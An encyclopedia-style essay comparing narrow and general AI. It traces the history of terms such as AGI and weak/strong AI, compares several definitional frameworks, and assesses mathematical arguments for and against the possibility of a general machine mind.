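# General-purpose and application-specific AI, and whether a mammal-like general mind can be built

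## What "weak", "narrow" and "general" AI mean

Narrow AI, or application-specific AI, is software for one task or a small set of related tasks, such as recognising faces, playing chess or transcribing speech. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks at about the level of a person. Many researchers have hoped to build one since the field began. Researchers disagree about where the boundary between narrow AI and AGI lies, and some doubt that there is a sharp one.

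Sceptics of AGI have long argued that today's successes are application-specific and that a general mind like a mammal's may have to wait until scientists better understand how brains produce minds. They therefore expect AI to become highly advanced but not general. An article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, presents nearly all of this view. It says that sixty years of research have advanced "weak AI" while "strong AI" remains elusive, perhaps because scientists cannot replicate what they do not completely understand. If so, it says, future learning machines will aid human analysts but never completely replace them. Parts of this view also appear in other papers. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (2019) equates weak AI with all AI of the present and near future. *To Root Artificial Intelligence Deeply in Basic Science for a New Generation*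 (2020) says AGI depends on uncovering how intelligence works in the human brain, and *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists our limited understanding of biological brains as a major obstacle.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A mammal-like general mind here means a system that keeps learning from its own experience, pursues its own goals and uses a body to cope with an unfamiliar physical world. A person could think such a system is a century away and still expect software to take over most office work within a few years. Another could expect both but doubt that either would be conscious. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a system is general, whether it is like a mammal and whether it has a mind. Much of the vocabulary blurs these questions, partly because of where it came from.

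### How the words got their meanings

The founders of the field wanted general intelligence. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the document that gave AI its name, they aimed at machines that behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human, and they did not distinguish between being good at one thing and being good at many. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* cites this forecast as typical of the first generation's confidence.

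Instead, people built and used expert systems, chess programs and speech recognisers. Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that until very recently every AI system in practical use was so plainly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise. Some researchers still wanted to pursue the original goal, but Goertzel told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines looked like "a nutcase".

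The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980 for two claims about computers and the mind, neither of which concerns how many tasks a program can do. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right programs really is a mind and literally understands things. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a very powerful tool for studying the mind. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) gives both definitions in Searle's own wording. Searle used the Chinese room thought experiment to try to refute the strong claim, and had no objection to the weak one. A program that could only play chess would confirm the strong claim if it truly understood chess, but the ability to do every job on earth would not confirm it without understanding.

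Engineers borrowed the terms "weak" and "strong" AI and changed their meaning. James (2020), in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, defines weak AI as systems designed for specific applications and strong AI as systems with general intellectual abilities. BBVA OpenMind, a Spanish bank's publishing project, credits the "specific tasks" meaning to Searle, which merges his usage with the engineers'. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) treats strong AI and AGI as synonyms, while *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) describes them as fundamentally different. When the AFCEA article calls strong AI elusive, a reader cannot tell whether it means a general machine, a conscious one or both, and each meaning would require different evidence to refute the claim.

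The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race between major powers. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The computer scientists who adopted the phrase a few years later learned of the paper only afterwards. Goertzel chose *Artificial General Intelligence* as the title for a collection of research papers after discussing it with several contributors, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The book, edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2005, and a conference series followed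 in 2006. The phrase appealed partly because it echoed "general intelligence" in psychology, the g factor behind IQ tests. Goertzel concedes that this connection adds little precision, since psychologists still dispute what IQ tests measure and nobody has a clear way to say whether cats or dogs are smarter.

### Breadth, skill, learning, autonomy and mind

Much of the argument over AGI arises because the term combines several properties. The easiest to separate are breadth of tasks and level of performance. Musser's example of a narrow but superhuman system is a pocket calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text, were barely articulate and often wrong, but they would attempt almost anything a user could put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived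 with language, a position he and Peter Norvig had already taken in 2023 about the chatbots of that year. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reply in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that AGI requires competence as well as breadth. In their view, a model that will write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct has breadth but does not yet perform well enough across its tasks.

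The number of tasks a system can already do is also distinct from its ability to learn new ones, and Goertzel emphasizes the latter. When the context or the task changes slightly, a person must usually reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system, whereas people adjust by themselves and carry over what they know. By this standard, Goertzel counts the LLMs of mid-2023 as narrow. They cover a wider range of tasks than any single human mind, but he argues that this range is limited to things people had already done and written about on the internet by the time of training. Humans worked out how to do many of those things within the last century, before which nobody had any idea how to do them.

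Agüera y Arcas disagrees with Goertzel about text prediction. He argues that predicting the next word is formally one narrow task, but doing it well takes grammar and broad knowledge of the world, and people can then ask the model to do an open-ended range of things. If Goertzel is right, LLMs should recombine known methods and fail where no precedent exists. Original solutions to unsolved problems would be hard to explain if LLMs had a closed scope.

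Autonomy is also distinct from generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems separately on autonomy, generality, the complexity of their goals and their power to affect their surroundings. Autonomy runs from A.0, where the system acts only as its human principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 because it drives without human control in most conditions, though it can do little except drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could do a much wider range of work but gets A.2 because a person had to start each task and check the result. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software tools, both get A.3 despite having almost nothing else in common. Morris and colleagues point out that people could build an AGI and choose to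 use it only as a tool or a consultant. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, also separate autonomy from learning. This is sensible because a system can run unsupervised for years without learning anything.

The property that people most often add to general AI without saying so is a mind. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now talk of AGI either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. Following Alan Turing, they treat whether a machine can think as independent of what it can do. This is a decision about measurement and does not answer Searle's question.

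### What would count as general

The oldest family of definitions compares AGI to the human mind. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Recent versions try to specify which tasks and which people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI should match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

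These definitions differ in whether they require human-like results or human-like workings, and the choice bears directly on the sceptical view. Gubrud's wording leans towards workings, since it refers to the brain's complexity and speed. Morris and colleagues choose results, and point out that today's neural networks perform well without learning as humans do. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) observe in *Unsocial Intelligence* that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, and that settling it by definition is bad practice. They are right, and the warning applies to sceptics and enthusiasts alike. If "works like a brain" is part of the definition of AGI, the claim that AGI needs neuroscience is true by definition and is not a finding about machines.

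Another family of definitions is based on learning. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, describes AGI as AI that is not specialised for specific tasks and can learn as broad a range of them as a human can. François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills. Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula scores an agent on how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. These definitions capture what is impressive about animals better than the others do, but their weak point is that the meaning of "learn" is unclear. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, asks whether instructions in a prompt count as learning, or fine-tuning (a further round of training on new examples), or retraining from scratch. Without an answer, a model with broad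 enough training can appear to learn something its training had already partly covered.

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It has the advantage of using something economists can measure, and it explicitly requires autonomy. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. They also worry about definitions that require deployment, because law or custom might keep a system out of a job it could do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the charter treats other kinds of work as less valuable, a moral judgement that should be presented as one. The charter also leaves unclear whether "work" includes manual work. Morris and colleagues suspect it does not, given that OpenAI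 closed its robotics division in 2021.

Morris and colleagues propose a grid with two axes, generality and performance. Generality is either "narrow", meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or "general", meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Performance is measured against adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people fluent in English.

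| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human labour |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
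| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still Emerging AGI, because they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. The grid handles uneven systems well, and it replaces the question of whether a system is AGI with how general it is and how well it performs. But Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent. Until someone settles the list, honest assessors can rate the same model differently.

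They also leave physical tasks off the list, saying that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not a precondition for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, because physical tasks are no harder to specify and score than mental ones. In a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, for instance, a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee. The exclusion matters to anyone interested in mammals because it removes most of what mammals do.

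Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two categories with degrees of generality, from G.0 to G.5. At G.0 a system can do nothing useful in any domain. At G.1 it has mastered one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that mastery even to a closely related task. G.2 covers a family of related tasks with a common structure, G.3 covers several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. They rate AlphaGo G.1, the Waymo car G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet G.3. This scale is more useful to anyone who has to regulate a self-driving car, which is more general than a chess engine but less general than a chatbot. The upper levels still have the old difficulty, though, because nobody can say when a system has moved from "several" domains to "most" without knowing how many domains there are.

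A scale of generality also assumes that specialised and general AI differ only in degree, which part of the AGI community rejects. Goertzel has long defended what he calls the core AGI hypothesis, that building a mind with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building a specialised one. If he is right, a smooth scale from AlphaGo to a full human equivalent is misleading, and progress from G.1 to G.3 is poor evidence that G.5 is near.

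### Narrowness as dependence on people

Kriuk defines narrowness by a test that resembles Goertzel's remark about reprogramming. A system is narrow relative to the setting in which people use it if a human has to step in whenever a change in that setting calls for different behaviour. If the system adapts by itself, it is not narrow. The test does not depend on how many tasks the system can perform.

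By this definition, most general-purpose models are narrow despite their thousands of uses, a surprising consequence that Kriuk accepts. People still write the prompts, choose which documents a model can use, fine-tune it for new clients and retrain it when the world changes. Kriuk regards each of these choices as a setting that a human tunes, much like the learning rates and layer counts of older systems. Scaling has widened the range of tasks that models can do, but building and running a leading model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more people than maintaining a narrow model did in 2016.

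Narrowness in this sense also comes in degrees, and Kriuk offers an "adaptivity index" to measure them:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a specialised system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, and a more adaptive system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the adaptive system scores (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needed all 50 settings would score zero however well it performed.

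The proposal accounts for the human labour behind systems that seem to run by themselves, which the other definitions miss. As a definition of "narrow", however, it has two defects. First, it conflicts with ordinary usage. Kriuk's own example of an adaptive system is a program that tunes itself to solve a certain class of differential equations and can do nothing else, yet the proposal counts it as less narrow than a chatbot. Second, it is vague about what counts as intervention. An office worker who gets a new assignment from a manager also changes behaviour, in a way, because of outside human action, but nobody calls the worker narrow for that reason. Telling a system what to do is different from rebuilding it so that it can do it, and a prompt may do either.

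### Four cases

Each definition can be applied to four examples: a chess engine such as Stockfish, a protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold, a squirrel, and an LLM agent of late 2026. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. This one is a language model inside a harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A user can ask it to repair a large program and leave it to work for hours. Morris and colleagues rated Stockfish and AlphaFold themselves. The other classifications apply each definition as worded, and several are open to argument.

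| Definition | Chess engine | Protein predictor | Squirrel | LLM agent, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cognitive tasks people typically do (Legg and Goertzel) | No | No | No | Many of them; disputed |
| Can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human (Shanahan) | No | No | No, but it does learn | Depends on what counts as learning |
| Outperforms humans at most valuable work (OpenAI) | No | No | No | No if manual work counts; otherwise disputed |
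| Performance and generality (Morris and colleagues) | Superhuman Narrow AI | Superhuman Narrow AI | No cell fits | General; Competent or higher if it holds up on most tasks |
| Degree of generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | G.1 | G.1 | Arguably G.3 | G.3, arguably G.4 |
| Who does the adapting (Kriuk) | People: narrow | People: narrow | The squirrel: not narrow | Mostly people: narrow, but less so than a chatbot |

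Some AI systems are clearly application-specific. The chess engine Stockfish beats every human at chess but cannot play Go. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, but it does nothing else. If all AI were like these two systems, the claim that today's successes are application-specific would be true under any of the proposed definitions.

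The squirrel fails every definition based on human cognition or human employment. It has no place on Morris and colleagues' grid, because its most obvious skills are physical and it would do worse than an unskilled person at most other tasks. But it forages, hides food and finds it again, builds nests and watches for predators. These tasks draw on different cognitive abilities, which is the test for G.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. That would put the squirrel level with ChatGPT-3.5, although their examples of such abilities are linguistic, logical and creative, so it might not qualify on a strict reading. Under Kriuk's definition, the squirrel is the only one of the four that clearly isn't narrow, because it finds another tree when someone fells its own, without an engineer having to adjust it.

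For the agent, the results are nearly reversed. It works at Morris and colleagues' Expert level or better in programming and mathematics, but people dispute whether it reaches even the Competent level on most other cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its Astra model, while Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. A typical agent can read the manual for unfamiliar software and put it to use within an hour, but the model is unchanged when the job is over, and whatever the agent picked up survives only as notes in the harness. Someone who counts those notes as learning will call the agent far more general than someone who does not. The agent does some of the adapting within a job by choosing its own steps and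 tools, which a 2023 chatbot could not do, but people still select its permissions, design its harness and train its successor.

The claim that current AI is application-specific is false of the agent if the term means "built for one application". The claim is defensible if the term means "dependent on people for adaptation", but a sceptic who switches from the first meaning to the second has changed the claim and should say so.

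The table does not cover whether something has a mind. Most people would say the squirrel has one, though it does badly on four of the six rows, and few would say AlphaFold does. Searle's strong AI is a thesis about whether running the right program amounts to having a mind, so it does not apply to the squirrel. Hardly anyone would raise it about a chess engine, but people often raise it about the agent, and rating the agent's breadth or skill cannot settle the question.

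## Mathematical arguments about whether general intelligence is possible

Several researchers have tried to determine mathematically whether a general mind is possible, or whether people could build one. Mammal brains provide a check on their arguments, because evolution produced these brains with finite time and energy. An argument that would also rule out brains has a false premise, unless "general" there means something that no brain has achieved.

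### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, as success at achieving goals across a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
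- μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job. It is a rule that gives the probability of the agent's next observation and next reward. The reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing, so the environment also sets the goal.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
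- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. They halved the weight for every extra bit in an environment's description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. They based this choice on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but hardly anyone would choose it. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that prefer the simpler kind of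 guess.

A specialised agent scores badly on this measure. If a description of chess takes 1,000 bits, playing perfectly adds only 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, while earning half the available reward in a single 10-bit environment adds about 0.0005. Legg and Hutter conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They are less sure how people would score, but they suspect that some learning algorithms might do better, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

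Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this halting problem. A tester can instead try an agent on a sample of environments, or replace K with a measure that also counts running time. Because Υ cannot be computed exactly, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a workable substitute. Legg and Hutter admit that K depends somewhat on the computer that runs the programs, and that choosing a different computer can reverse the ranking of two agents.

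The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is not computable either. So no computer can be perfectly intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, though brains and machines could still have a wide range of scores below the maximum. Legg and Hutter knew of no upper limit on Υ for feasible machines, but they suggested that if someone proved one and people scored above it, then something in human thought would be beyond any computer.

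### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics thought the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, was a mathematical argument against general intelligence. The theorem concerns methods that search for the best solution to a problem without checking the same candidate twice. Any two such methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. A similar result holds for learning from examples.

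A small example shows why. A learner has seen that berries A and B are safe to eat and must judge whether berry C is too. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely for C whatever A and B were like, the learner will be right half the time, however clever it is. With two unseen berries, C and D, there are four possible combinations of safe and unsafe. The table compares a learner that expects the pattern to continue with one that expects it to reverse.

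| Truth about C and D | Correct answers, "continue" learner | Correct answers, "reverse" learner | Probability if all labellings are equally likely | Probability in a slightly regular world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 2 | 0 | 25% | 40% |
| Safe, unsafe | 1 | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Unsafe, safe | 1 | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 0 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| Average correct | | | 1.0 for both | 1.2 for "continue", 0.8 for "reverse" |

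The tie disappears as soon as the world is even slightly regular. Assuming that all labellings are equally likely is a strong assumption, because almost all possible labellings are noise. Of all the ways to label 100 berries, fewer than one in a million have a description even 20 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. The theorem therefore assumes that past experience carries no information about the future. Legg and Hutter reply to their critics that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it gives more weight to simple environments.

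The theorem's assumption is false in our world, because animals do learn. If it were true, no animal could learn which berries to avoid, and a brain would waste energy. The theorem still implies that a learner beats chance only if its built-in expectations, which researchers call its inductive bias, suit its world. It leaves open how many human or animal problems a single set of expectations could cover.

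### The argument for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the no-free-lunch theorem as part of a wider case against AGI as a goal. They begin by arguing that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and these abilities feel easy because they matter so much. Many of them are hard for computers, while chess is easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. A programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. People also cannot echolocate as some animals do. They can adapt impressively, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared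 them for.

The chess example conflates skill at one task with the breadth of tasks a mind can learn, which the previous section separated. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human performance at chess has a low limit, but they don't show how many other things he can learn to do. The human inability to echolocate is better evidence because it concerns breadth.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argued that brains are general in the way a Turing machine is, which is a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

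Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in that sense. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and think it would make little difference if they were. Real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. The fraction is certainly tiny, since there are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no answer to each string of ten bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

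Neither side's standard is much use for comparing minds. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory added is also equivalent to a Turing machine, and nobody thinks it intelligent, though Hassabis's claim about learning requires more than this equivalence. Almost all of the problems that people cannot handle are patternless, like the berry labellings, and no conceivable machine could handle more than a minute fraction of them either. If this limit makes humans specialised, every conceivable machine is specialised too, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a chess engine.

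Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument from finite resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so they reject as infeasible any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. Even ordinary planning problems become intractable in the worst case, but an agent can avoid those cases by restricting its goals and settings. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at each of them, which is called negative transfer. Many large models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, which the paper regards as specialisation inside an apparently general system. It argues that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry, and cites AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve.

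The argument holds in the limiting case of infinitely many unrelated tasks, but nobody needs a machine that performs them all. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that shared training helps when tasks have a common structure. Whether a specialist outperforms a generalist on a realistic list of tasks therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, which only experiments can establish. A system that achieves its breadth through internal specialists would still be broad, much as a brain with a visual cortex is.

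They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns the structure of unlabelled data, and from world models, which let a system predict the consequences of its actions and so plan ahead. They doubt that LLMs will be enough, partly because of a calculation of LeCun's. If each word-piece a model produces has a probability e of being wrong, then an answer of n pieces is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 pieces and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them. An agent that tests its own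 program and corrects the faults violates the second assumption, which helps to explain how today's agents can work for hours.

Despite the paper's title, this goal gives little support to the view that AI will stay application-specific. A machine that could learn to outdo people at every human task would meet Shanahan's definition of AGI, which also concerns the ability to learn. Once it had learned those tasks, it would meet most other definitions too. To average its learning speed over many tasks, a tester must also choose and weight the tasks, as Legg and Hutter had to. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "useful". Their argument treats evolved brains as the leading example of specialisation, so it gives no reason to think that a machine could not be as broad as a person.

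### A proof about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much bolder claim. They say they have proved that nobody can build human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning with a realistic amount of computing. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and give this engineer every advantage. Their argument has the following steps.

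1. Human cognition is a form of computation, so some program reproduces human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant this for the sake of argument.
2. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples as time allows from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it, and the data contain no errors or bias.
3. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, to find a program A no longer than some limit K.
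4. The standard of success is very low. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, a random choice is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Program A has to reach |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink faster than that either.
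5. A problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. It supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some efficient program of limited size predicts the labels perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
6. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One would feed it the labelled samples as though they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second.
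7. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Dr. Ingenia's problem has none either.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that departs from human behaviour in a huge number of situations, however impressive it looks. They add that engineers cannot avoid this problem by building one mental capacity at a time, because any fast way to build and join the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole.

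Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw at step 6. In step 2, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 6 the learning method receives samples from whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those samples. Step 6 is valid only if Dr. Ingenia's method is required to work on every such distribution, and then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

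Guerzhoy shows how much the substitution matters by applying the same proof to image recognition. Nothing in the mathematics describes human behaviour, so one could replace "human cognition" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to classify them, though neural networks have done so since 2012. One could even "prove" that a computer cannot feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Similarly, SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, is hard in general, but many instances are easy because of their structure. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. For example, a record of human chess moves contains only legal moves.

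To repair the proof, one would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. One possible route uses the fact that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including some that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could infer the method from the results. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the written steps, or the same algorithm as computer code, and either would make learning much easier. A repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, since a learning method that suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would not. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) also treats the proof as flawed. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes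 a general obstacle to proofs of this type, which is that NP-hardness, the standard measure of difficulty, is about worst cases, while learning is about typical cases drawn from some distribution.

Step 5 also depends on an unproven assumption. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) showed that a problem of this type is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof uses random choices to convert one problem into another. The NP-hard problem has no fast solution only if some of those checkable problems cannot be solved quickly, even by algorithms that use randomness. If P equals NP, meaning that all of them can be solved quickly, the Ingenia theorem fails. Most specialists have long believed that P and NP differ, but the question is open.

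A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard version of SAT, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The Ingenia theorem does not need this hypothesis and so is unaffected. But "intractable" in the theorem means only that the required time eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and write that any attempt to reach human-level complexity must consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone does not imply a particular rate of growth, and the hypothesis that researchers would normally have added to get an exponential rate is false. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) raises a related objection,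 that complexity theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, whereas human minds and real computers are finite.

Even a repaired proof would not apply to many forms of AGI, because it concerns imitation of human behaviour. A machine that did every job better than people, but in ways no human would, could fail Dr. Ingenia's test and still meet OpenAI's definition of AGI.

The theorem does not rule out brains, since step 1 grants that a suitable program exists. But it has awkward consequences for how they develop. Children acquire a language and much of a culture from samples of what other people do, which they could not do if those samples might come from any distribution. They succeed because evolution gave them expectations that suit human behaviour, and evolution was a search with finite resources. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution took hundreds of millions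 of years and had no target. That is a reasonable ground for doubting that engineers will succeed soon, but it is a historical argument, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the human mind mathematically. This is the most explicit version of the view that a general mind can't be built until the brain is understood, though Landgrebe and Smith think the necessary understanding will never come. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. The brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. No complex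 system can be modelled this way, so AGI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean a system whose behaviour depends on its history, not just on the last step or two, and for which averages over time or over many cases lose essential information. Their main example is conversation. They consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they argue that speakers shape each exchange by their intentions of the moment, so there is no fixed distribution of conversations from which engineers could draw adequate training data.

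Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is complex in this sense, but disputes the other premises. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that today's mathematics cannot predict such systems. To show that artificial general intelligence is impossible, they would have to prove that no future mathematics could predict them either, and they do not. The textbook on complex systems that they cite explicitly rejects the idea that such systems are beyond understanding and calls them algorithmic.

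Rapaport also denies that AGI requires emulation. An emulation goes through the same internal steps as the original, while a simulation needs only to produce the same results, and most AI researchers want the results. The results do not have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars that are as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport thinks the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

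The argument's weakest point is its demand for prediction. A meteorologist cannot predict the weather on a given day next year, but can run a simulation that produces realistic weather for that day. Similarly, a machine could hold a sensible conversation even if no one could predict what a particular person would have said. LLMs now converse fluently on almost any subject, though their developers wrote no equations for human speakers. Whether this is mastery of language is disputed, but it is much more than one would expect if no adequate training data could exist.

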